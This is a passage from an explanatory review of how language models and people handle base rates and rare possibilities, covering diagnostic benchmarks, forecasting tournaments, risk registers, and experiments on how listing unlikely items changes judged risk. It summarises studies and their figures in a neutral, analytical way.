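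| Strategy | Correct on the journal's cases | Correct on all 2,090 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 90% | 4% |
| Always answer B | 10% | 96% |

A developer who used the journal's cases to choose between two models would pick one that always guessed the rare disease over one that accurately reflected how common each disease is, because the second would score poorly on those cases.

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has faced this criticism. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was finding rare diseases without recognising common ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system along with a test based on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that McDuff and colleagues had also used. The system starts with little information and decides what to ask, which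 tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the full case supplies the answers. The researchers reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 added a set of more typical emergency department cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that version, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

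| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO scored only 3 points lower on the emergency cases than on the journal cases. Its score should have dropped sharply if it had succeeded on the journal cases mainly by guessing rare diseases. The physicians scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases than they had on the journal cases with reference materials, so the system's lead shrank from 47 points to 33. Hard cases therefore exaggerated the system's advantage, but most of it remained. Denying the physicians reference materials also exaggerated it, since the system was almost four times as accurate as physicians without them and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with them.

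This is good evidence that a current system can diagnose ordinary emergencies as well as medical puzzles. It is weaker evidence about lists, because the score depends on the final diagnosis after a series of questions and tests. A model that gets the final diagnosis right may still have given a rare disease a 5% probability along the way when the correct figure was 0.01%. People with a headache at home also have a different mix of diseases from people in an emergency department, and they often get a list after typing one sentence.

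Researchers have also started to test models on real patients' cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study of an OpenAI reasoning model at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In one experiment, the model diagnosed past patients of the hospital's emergency department, using the information available at three points between arrival and admission. Across the study, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The earliest point is the most relevant to a list of possible causes, because base rates matter most when there are few findings. But the researchers graded the accuracy of the diagnoses, so it is still unclear whether the model gave unlikely diseases the right weight.

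### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test would enrol consecutive patients, such as everyone who comes in with a headache over a certain period, however ordinary the cause turns out to be. Their diseases would then occur at the frequencies that a model's probabilities are supposed to match. The model would have to write its list from the information available at the start and give a probability for each item and for "something else".

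The penalty for a mistake also depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, a common choice, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. The table shows how much each of two mistakes in a headache list adds to the average penalty under each rule.

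| Mistake | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Tension headache at 55% when the truth is 45% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Brain tumour at 3% when the truth is 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.030 |

Overstating the tumour's probability 300-fold barely affects the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises it as the worse mistake, so it is better suited to testing rare possibilities.

Checking a model's stated probability for a single one-in-ten-thousand disease would take an enormous number of patients, but researchers could pool the rare diseases across lists. If 20,000 patients each got a list with five rare diseases, at an average stated probability of 0.1%, about 100 of those 100,000 items should be correct. If only 10 were, the model would be overstating the probability of rare diseases about tenfold.

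The evaluation should also penalize false leads. Suppose a model adds ten diseases to every list, each with a true probability of 0.01%, and each leads to a test. With the figures from the earlier example of ten tests, 1,000 patients would have 10,000 tests, which would produce about 500 false alarms and catch about one disease. The net loss would be roughly 14,500 units, but top-k accuracy with a long enough list would show only a slight improvement. In practice, the number of tests would depend on the people reading the list, so researchers would have to record what doctors and patients did with it.

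Finally, the researchers would have to follow up every patient, including those who had no tests. Otherwise a disease that nobody looked for would count as absent, and a model that correctly listed it would lose marks.

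## Base rates in textbook problems, forecasts and risk lists

Researchers can check how models use base rates outside medicine with textbook probability problems, which have exact answers, and forecasting questions, whose answers are known once the date has passed. Current models do well at forecasting, and even some older ones did well on textbook problems, but few of these tests involve anything as improbable as a headache being caused by a brain tumour.

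### Doctors, nurses and surgery

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to repeat a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, collecting 420 responses from each model. The models were told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. They estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate should have been.

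Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, but the problem was a weak test of whether they use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which implies that whoever performed the surgery is the doctor, whatever the base rate. The base rate would have mattered if the models had estimated that surgery was, for example, 20 times as common among doctors as among nurses. GPT-4o's median starting estimate was a 73% chance that the man was the doctor. From there, the probability that the surgeon is the doctor should rise to 98% for a man and 88% for a woman, while someone who ignored the base rate would say 95% for both.

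The order of the questions also affected the models more than it affected people. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions in which it had already estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. When it made that estimate last, its median probability was 95%. A person asking about a headache doesn't usually ask first how common each cause is.

In a second study, with 840 responses from each model, the models solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated a statement by "Person X", who had learned that a man and a woman both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The ratings measured how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was, each on a scale from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models gave low ratings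 to reasoning they had just used.

That is only partly fair. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models had answered in the first study, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The severity is harder to defend, since Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness every time. If models were also reluctant to mention that a disease is more common in one sex, that would matter for diagnosis, but the study didn't test this.

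### Why solving a puzzle isn't enough

Larger sets of puzzles suggest that models have improved. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, most from 2023 and 2024, on classic questions from psychology. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

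Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave three models pairs of problems that differed only in whether they contained something known to bias people. On judgement problems, the biasing version shifted the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Prompts meant to reduce the bias slightly reduced accuracy. The score combines base rate neglect with three other biases, such as continuing a project because of money already spent, so it doesn't measure base rate neglect separately.

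The "Linda" problem can cause similar confusion. Many people think Linda, a politically active woman, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible however common either group is, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The problem tests whether people understand conjunctions ("A and B"), so a benchmark that counts it under base rate neglect is measuring something else.

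Bini and colleagues include GPT-4 among the models whose answers about beliefs were mostly rational, but in the comparison with clinicians it greatly overestimated the probability of a urinary tract infection. A textbook problem usually gives the base rate and requires a probability as the answer, which is a strong hint to use the base rate. The best-known problems also appear, with solutions, in the kind of text used to train models. Someone who asks what could cause a headache gives no base rate and doesn't request a probability, so the model has to supply the base rate of each cause and use it without a hint.

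### Forecasting results

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody can look up the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments for bots, which combine one or more models with tools such as news search. It compares the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 points a year before that. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

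In *FutureEval spring results*, a team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the other team gave it. A 20-point lead for the professionals means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A lead of 0.26 points means the bots' probability was about 0.3% lower.

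Another benchmark gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

These results are impressive, but most of the questions weren't about rare events. In the spring tournament, 33% of yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". Metaculus also told its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Someone asking a model what could go wrong probably wouldn't include that advice.

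Models do much worse without access to news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and no other information. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. A constant forecast equal to the actual share of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. That forecast had the benefit of hindsight, but the models still beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. The score of 0.216 implies that roughly a third of the questions resolved "yes", so this wasn't a test of rare events either.

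### Questions whose answer is rarely yes

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested two small models, with and without news articles, on 500 questions of which only 15% resolved "yes". In one version, they also told the models to pay attention to base rates and discount speculation, and gave them fewer, more relevant articles.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
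| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news and base rate instruction | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes-3-8B without news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| 15% for every question | 15% | 0.127 |
| Market prices | Not given | 0.074 |

Both models greatly overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", and news made this worse. But news also slightly improved their ranking of the questions by likelihood, so a list based on these forecasts could be in a better order and still overstate how likely each item is. The base rate instruction seems to have helped, though the stricter choice of articles may explain some of the improvement.

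Individual errors could be large. A model estimated a 25% chance that Nice would win the 2025–26 French football league, while the market price implied 1%. It estimated a 15% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by the end of June, and the market again implied 1%. These examples may not be typical, because Lu and Zhang chose them to illustrate the effects of fake news, but the model made both forecasts before any fake articles were added.

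News could lead models to overestimate the chance of rare events because journalists write more about what might happen than about what probably won't. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats anything on the topic as strong evidence. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) also found that news made forecasts worse in some subjects, because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. These findings are the best evidence that models drift towards vivid scenarios, although Lu and Zhang tested models far smaller than the leading ones.

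Larger models have calibration problems too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model was overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the benchmark's uninformed baseline. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration. In Metaculus's spring tournament, though, bots with more reasoning beat their standard versions in all eight pairs. Those bots had recent news and combined five forecasts per question, which may have prevented some of the overconfidence.

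Combining forecasts can create the opposite problem. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and averages ten forecasts. Its probabilities clustered too far from 0% and 100%. Averaging may be one reason, since nine forecasts of 1% and one of 30% average to 3.9%. Changing the prompt mostly failed to fix the clustering, so the developers applied a formula that multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3. This turns 30% into 19%, 10% into 2.2% and 3% into 0.24%. The formula improved the overall score, but most of the gain came from forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%. The formula could be badly wrong for rare events without changing that score much.

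### Past frequencies and minimum probabilities

Some makers of forecasting bots have them calculate base rates, for example by counting how often similar events have happened. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's analyses, 40% of the top 15 prizewinners in one tournament did this, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Prompts with "Bayesian" in the title did worse than others, so calculating the frequency may help more than telling a model to reason like a statistician. The evidence is weak because it comes from surveys that compared many features at once. In the spring 2026 survey, no feature remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

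Thirty-eight percent of the prizewinners set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, which is more troubling for anyone who wants small probabilities. Suppose a bot would forecast 0.01%, but its maker has set a minimum of 1%. The minimum lowers the bot's score on Metaculus's scale by about one point if the event doesn't happen, and raises it by about 460 points if it does. The minimum therefore improves the bot's average score if events the bot gives a 0.01% chance happen more than about once in 460 questions, perhaps because the bot sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news.

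Setting a minimum probability of 1% can be the best way for a bot to win a forecasting tournament, but a headache list from that bot would put a brain tumour at 1%, which is 100 times too high. The minimum can also make the bot useless for telling rare possibilities apart.

Prediction markets show that much better calibration is possible for very unlikely events. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined purchases on Polymarket, where a token pays one dollar if an event happens. People bought tokens for very unlikely events at an average price of 1.17 cents, and these paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than the prices implied. That small gap meant buyers lost about 19% of their money. Even so, a market that prices a 0.94% event at 1.17% is far more accurate than a model that gives 25% when the market gives 1%.

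### How scores hide the error

For an event with a true probability of 1%, the table shows how much worse different forecasts score on average than a forecast of exactly 1%.

| Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss | Events expected in 100 such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 | 10 |

A forecaster who says 3% for events that happen 1% of the time overstates their frequency threefold, but this worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0004. That is a sixtieth of the smallest advantage the Claude models had over a constant forecast in Li and colleagues' test. In an example from AIA Forecaster, raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024, though it cuts the stated chance of being wrong from 0.5% to 0.1%.

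Metaculus's logarithmic score is more sensitive, but its tournaments are too small to detect the error. If every question concerned a 1% event, and the professionals gave it 1% while the bots gave it 3%, the professionals would lead by about 0.9 points per question. The margin of error in the spring tournament was larger, at about 3.6 points either way. The bots could therefore overstate the probability of every rare event threefold and still tie statistically with the professionals. Few of the questions concern rare events, which makes the error even harder to detect.

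Counting events directly doesn't help much in a small sample. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance of exactly one event in 100 questions. If it is 3%, the chance is still 15%. With 1,000 questions, the expected counts are 10 and 30, which are much easier to tell apart.

Yes-or-no questions can also fail to show that a model exaggerates extreme outcomes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for ranges of outcomes in situations with accelerating growth, including simulated epidemics, COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. More capable models raised the upper end of their ranges too far, as if the growth would continue, while the lower end hardly changed.

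A question such as "will there be more than 1,000 cases?" doesn't test how well a model estimates the extremes. A model that correctly gives that outcome a 60% chance gets the same score whether it thinks the worst plausible case is 5,000 or 5 million. When Merrill and colleagues used scores that included the extremes, the more capable models scored worse than the less capable ones instead of better. This matters for lists of what could go wrong because disasters lie at the upper end of the range.

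### Risk registers and warnings

A risk register is a table of what could go wrong with a project, usually with ratings for likelihood and impact. A hazard analysis works through how the parts of a machine or process could fail. Models can draft both, but there is little direct evidence about the quality of these drafts, particularly on whether they rank risks by actual frequency.

Comparing a model's list with an expert's would mostly reveal what the model left out. Suppose an expert names 10 risks, and a model names 40, including 9 of the expert's. The comparison shows that the model missed one risk, but not whether its other 31 are padding or risks that the expert missed. Incident records could settle this for common risks, but not easily for rare ones. If a register lists 200 risks that each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, the organisation should expect one incident every five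 years. Researchers would have to combine records from many organisations to judge whether a model had put those risks in the right order.

The usual format of a risk register also makes exaggeration hard to see. Many registers rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If a likelihood of 1 means "below 1%", a disaster with an impact of 5 scores 5 whether its probability is 0.9% or 0.001%, so a model could overstate the probability 900-fold without changing any number in the register.

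Warnings about armed conflict offer a more direct test, because researchers can check which ones came true. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two older models on whether conflicts would escalate. Without any supplied evidence, the models produced these results in seven countries that receive little coverage:

| | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 | 210 |
| Warnings | 210 | 145 |
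| Escalations predicted | 53 of 53 | 32 of 53 |
| False alarms | 157 | 113 |

Llama predicted escalation every time, so its warnings didn't help identify the more dangerous conflicts. GPT-4o was more selective, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. Conflicts escalated in about 25% of cases, so choosing cases at random would have done slightly better.

GPT-4o also predicted escalation too often in some countries and too rarely in others. It predicted escalation in all 30 cases from Myanmar, where 3 escalated, but missed all 11 escalations among 30 cases from Ethiopia. It also missed every escalation in the four most heavily covered countries. Counting past escalations might have prevented some of these errors, although the models had to answer yes or no and so couldn't give a 10% chance. The test provides little evidence about current systems with access to news.

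Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lists adding needless caveats and refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms as forms of excessive caution. But someone who asks what could go wrong has requested a list of harms, and this rule doesn't set how unlikely a harm has to be before the model should leave it out.

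## When naming rare items lowers the judged risk

Several experiments have found that adding items to a list can lower the risk people perceive, although critics of long lists expect each extra disease or disaster to make readers more worried. People judged a category of events less probable after reading unusual examples of it, and they judged a drug's side effects less serious when the list included some mild ones. These results seem to contradict the evidence that naming a possibility makes people judge it more probable, but the experiments mostly asked people to judge different things.

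### Unusual examples of a category

In a 1999 study, students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause". This result contradicts support theory, the main basis for the claim that naming items raises the judged risk.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, followed this up with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. In one of their eight examples, Sarah is a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and students estimated the probability that she hates some types of pets. For some students the question named a typical pet to hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and for others it named an unusual one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups answered the question with no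 animal named, after studying a list of words that included one of these animals.

| Example | Named in the question | Studied beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| Unusual | 44.6% | 55.0% |
| None | 56.2% | |

The unusual example lowered the average by about 12 points, but only when the question named it. Having horses in mind made no difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis covered only seven examples and the results varied between them. The researchers dropped an eighth example because students didn't rate it as expected.

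Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern with other categories. Typical examples had no effect on the estimates, and unusual ones lowered them. Participants judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". A later paper, *Relating Online Word Predictions and Offline Probability Judgments*, also found that unusual examples reliably lowered estimates, while typical ones didn't consistently raise them.

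Sloman and colleagues think people judge a category by whichever members come to mind. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of cancer and heart attacks, but someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly of those three and may not think of cancer at all. Naming typical examples changes the judgment little because people would have thought of them anyway.

Averaging could have the same effect. Suppose someone comparing natural with unnatural deaths assigns 6 units of support each to heart disease and cancer, 1 each to asthma and flu, and 4 to all unnatural causes together. The table shows the probability of a natural death for three ways of combining these figures.

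| What the reader does | "A natural cause" | "Asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds asthma and flu to the rest | 12/16 = 75% | 14/18 = 78% |
| Adds them, but forgets cancer | 12/16 = 75% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Averages the diseases | 6/10 = 60% | 3.5/7.5 = 47% |

People sometimes average the likelihoods of several possibilities instead of adding them. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, although it can't be. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe a similar result in which people judged Linda, the politically active woman from the bank teller problem, more likely to be a journalist than "a journalist or a realtor". They report that the error didn't occur when the question was about a randomly selected American, and suggest that people average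 when they judge how well a description fits and add when they think about frequencies.

Unusual examples don't always lower a judgment. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 152 Italian students estimated how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning quick steps, such as adding italics, shortened the estimates. Mentioning a slow step, inserting phonetic symbols, led to longer estimates, though not significantly longer than mentioning no steps. By analogy, naming a rare disease that fits a patient's symptoms badly could make "a serious cause" seem less likely, and naming one that fits them well could make it seem more likely.

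The variety of the examples also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, found that people judged a category more likely when its examples were varied than when they were similar. They thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Listing "brain tumour, brain abscess or another serious cause" might therefore make serious causes seem less likely than listing "brain tumour, carbon monoxide poisoning or another serious cause".

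Detail can also lower an estimate just by making the description harder to read. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, attributed drops in estimates in six studies to this difficulty. They found the drops especially when people already had the details in mind.

Separate estimates can also be too low. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions under which people's probabilities for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%, a pattern called superadditivity. They attribute it partly to people thinking less about the possibilities they aren't judging. Suppose a patient must have one of two obscure diseases. Someone who knows little evidence for either might give each a 40% chance when asked about it alone, without considering that the evidence for the other is just as weak.

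### Mild side effects beside serious ones

A patient can have several side effects at once, so an additional one, even if mild, can't make a drug safer. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether mentioning mild side effects makes a drug seem safer, in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the others heard a version without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. The table shows how severe people found the side effects of five drugs, on a scale from 1 to 7.

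| Drug | Serious and mild side effects | Serious side effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol (fictional) | 5.52 | 5.85 |

The differences are small, with a pooled effect of 0.285 standard deviations, but they are all in the same direction. People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of its serious side effects than people who heard the shorter one, so inattention doesn't explain the differences.

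Sivanathan and Kakkar call this "argument dilution" and explain it by averaging, but it can't be a simple average. Xylopinol had four serious side effects, including liver problems and suicidal thoughts, and two mild ones, headache and dry mouth. If people would have rated the mild ones at 1 alone, a simple average of all six would be about 4.2, well below the observed 5.52. Giving each mild effect about 15% of the weight of a serious one produces the observed rating.

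A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because people could take "how serious are the drug's side effects?" to mean their average seriousness. But people also gave Xylopinol a lower rating for the overall risk of using it (5.29 against 5.60), which is harder to defend. The claim that dilution makes drugs more attractive has less support. For Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol, the researchers found no direct effect of the longer list on attractiveness, only an indirect one in which people who thought the side effects less severe also found the drug more attractive.

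Formatting removed the effect. When the serious side effects of Xylopinol were in large, bold red type and the mild ones in ordinary black, the average rating was 5.84, almost the same as for the serious side effects alone. Such formatting is useful because drug advertisers can't leave out the mild side effects. American rules require them to disclose each specific risk (Zikmund-Fisher, 2017, *More risks can feel less risky*).

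Dilution means something different in a list of possible causes, because the causes are alternatives. If a headache comes from tension, it probably doesn't come from a tumour, so mild causes should reduce a reader's worry in proportion to their probability. Suppose each of the two dangerous causes in the earlier headache list has a severity of 100 and each of the six mild ones has a severity of 1. A reader who weights all eight equally gets an average severity of about 26. With the illustrative probabilities from the weighted list, and counting "something else" as mild, the average is about 1.06. Adding eight more mild causes would lower the equally weighted average to about 13, which is closer to 1.06 but still far too high.

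### Far-fetched alternatives

A long list can also make its leading item seem more likely. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students about imaginary surveys. In one, children chose their favourite dinner, and the students rated how likely pizza was to come first. Some saw only pizza and hamburger, while others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Across ten such questions, adding two implausible options ("duds") raised the average rating of the main option from 8.55 to 9.37 on an 11-point scale. Ratings of the other plausible option rose too, though only one of them could have come first.

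The effect depended on how people expressed their confidence. In a second experiment, 111 students either made an imaginary bet of up to $5 or gave a percentage. A third experiment used new factual questions, such as which of several cities lies on the Mediterranean.

| Measure | Without duds | With duds |
|---|---|---|
| Bets, survey questions | $3.36 | $3.77 |
| Percentages, survey questions | 67.3% | 68.6% |
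| Bets, factual questions | $2.92 | $3.28 |
| Percentages, factual questions | 57.7% | 59.2% |

The increases were statistically significant for the bets but not for the percentages. Windschitl and Chambers think asking for a number reminds people that probabilities have to add up to 100%.

If people are drawn towards equal shares, going from two options to four should lower the estimate for the main one, because its equal share drops from 50% to 25%. With the weight of 0.3 used earlier, the estimate should fall by 7.5 points. Instead it rose slightly, so either the pull towards equal shares must be weak when the extra items are obviously implausible, or something must offset it.

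Pizza may look like a stronger candidate by contrast with eggplant parmesan. Or people may average the alternatives, so the duds make the competition look weaker. A fourth experiment supports the contrast explanation. Students rated how much children like pizza compared with all dinner foods, and the average rating for such questions still rose from 7.20 to 7.62 on a nine-point scale when the duds were on the list. Averaging the alternatives wouldn't change how good pizza itself seems.

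The strongest rival to an outcome affects how sure people feel of that outcome more than the other rivals do. In *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty* (Windschitl and Young, 2001), people imagined holding 17 raffle tickets. They felt surer of winning when five other players held 8, 8, 9, 8 and 9 tickets than when the five held 7, 6, 16, 6 and 7, though the five held 42 in total both times. A patient might similarly feel surer of a diagnosis with five weak rivals than of an equally probable one with a single strong rival.

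### Small percentages that add up

People sometimes average probabilities even when they are given numbers. In 2023, Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported that people think an outcome is less likely when they see the probability of each way it could happen. They called this the "unlikelihood effect". It also occurs with good outcomes, such as winning, according to UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers*.

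*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reports six experiments on the effect. Participants read that everyone has a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Some read that one species of flea was responsible, and others read about seven species with probabilities such as 8% and 10%. They then marked the total likelihood on a slider without numbers. People who saw seven small probabilities gave lower answers on average, but most still answered close to 58%. A minority gave very low answers, and some explained that they had averaged the figures.

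The effect was 0.70 standard deviations in the basic version. Adding a pie chart cut it to 0.23, and having people solve a similar addition problem first eliminated it. In another scenario, people read 21 probabilities of 2 to 8% that added up to 96%, without being told the total. The effect there was 1.39 standard deviations, or 0.87 with a pie chart.

A weighted list should therefore give the combined probability for groups of items. Suppose a model lists 20 independent ways a project could fail, each with a probability of 3%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, but a reader who averages the probabilities will think the project is fairly safe.

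### One item or the whole list

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, describes scenario exercises that resemble many questions people ask models. Specialists imagined many possible futures for a country in detail and estimated the probability of each. Their estimates added up to well over 100%. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many different ideas "foxes". They were usually the better forecasters, but in these exercises they inflated their estimates more than experts committed to one big idea.

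This fits the experiments on unusual examples, because Tetlock's experts judged each future separately, while the students judged a whole category at once. For judgments of a whole category, support theory's rule that describing the category by its cases never lowers its support is wrong when the cases are unusual. Its rule that cases get at least as much support when judged separately as when judged together can still hold. Redelmeier and colleagues' doctors also gave each named diagnosis its own probability, which may be why naming three familiar diseases raised their combined probability even though typical examples had no effect on Sloman and colleagues' participants. The fault tree experiments fit this too, because splitting a branch mattered more than adding detail to it.

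Memory could explain both kinds of result. According to the model in *Memory and Probability*, mentioning an unlikely event helps people recall similar events, so they overestimate its probability, but they neglect it when nobody mentions it. A reader recalling cases of cirrhosis may recall fewer cases of cancer, and would then overestimate the risk of cirrhosis while underestimating the risk of the whole category.

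Averaging also helps to explain why Redelmeier and colleagues' students recommended more scans after reading about four serious conditions, while Sivanathan and Kakkar's participants were less concerned after reading about extra side effects in drug advertisements. Adding serious conditions to sinusitis raises the average severity, whereas adding mild side effects to serious ones lowers it.

### Predictions for lists written by models

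None of these experiments used a list written by a model, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the closest evidence.

| Model's list | What the reader judges | Likely effect | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and dangerous causes on separate lines | The chance of one rare disease | Too high | Redelmeier and colleagues, Tetlock |
| "A serious cause, such as" two obscure diseases | The chance of any serious cause | Lower than without the examples | Sloman and colleagues |
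| A strong candidate followed by far-fetched ones | Confidence in the strong candidate | Higher, unless the reader thinks in numbers | Windschitl and Chambers |
| Serious and trivial risks of a plan, mixed together | How dangerous the plan is | Lower than with the serious risks alone | Sivanathan and Kakkar |
| Many risks, each with a small percentage | The chance that something goes wrong | Too low, unless the list gives a total | Ingendahl and colleagues |

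The prediction about plans is probably the most reliable, because a list of side effects, like a list of a plan's risks, names things that could go wrong, and the result held for five drugs. Putting the serious risks under their own heading might prevent the effect, as red type did for the serious side effects.

The prediction about far-fetched candidates is the least certain. Windschitl and Chambers chose duds that almost everyone would dismiss, and they expected any alternative people took seriously to lower confidence in the main option. A brain tumour is an improbable cause of a headache, but a frightened reader may not dismiss it. So the same list could make a calm reader more confident that the cause is tension and a worried reader less confident.

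## What doctors do with machine-made diagnosis lists

Doctors often adopt diagnoses from machine-made lists, including wrong ones. In written cases, a list helps doctors when it contains the right diagnosis and may hurt when it doesn't. In trials with real patients, lists and similar advice have made little measurable difference to patients' health. Only one of these trials counted the tests doctors ordered.

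### Lists with and without the right answer

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 16 written cases. The cases came from real patients, most of them with common illnesses such as pneumonia, heart failure and asthma. The doctors had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses. Half of the doctors also saw a list of ten diagnoses from the software that had taken the patient's history. The researchers chose eight cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis and eight in which it did not.

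| Answers that included the right diagnosis | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 57% | 56% |
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84% | 73% |
| List missed the right diagnosis | 31% | 39% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible. The list seems to have improved accuracy when it contained the right diagnosis and reduced it by somewhat less when it didn't, so the effects nearly cancelled out. If the estimates are correct, a list like this improves overall accuracy only when it contains the right diagnosis in more than about 40% of cases.

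Harada and colleagues also counted two kinds of error. When the list contained the right diagnosis, doctors left it out of their answer 15.9% of the time. In 14.8% of all cases, every diagnosis the doctor wrote was a wrong one from the list. Interns made this second error in 25% of cases and fully trained doctors in 9.4%.

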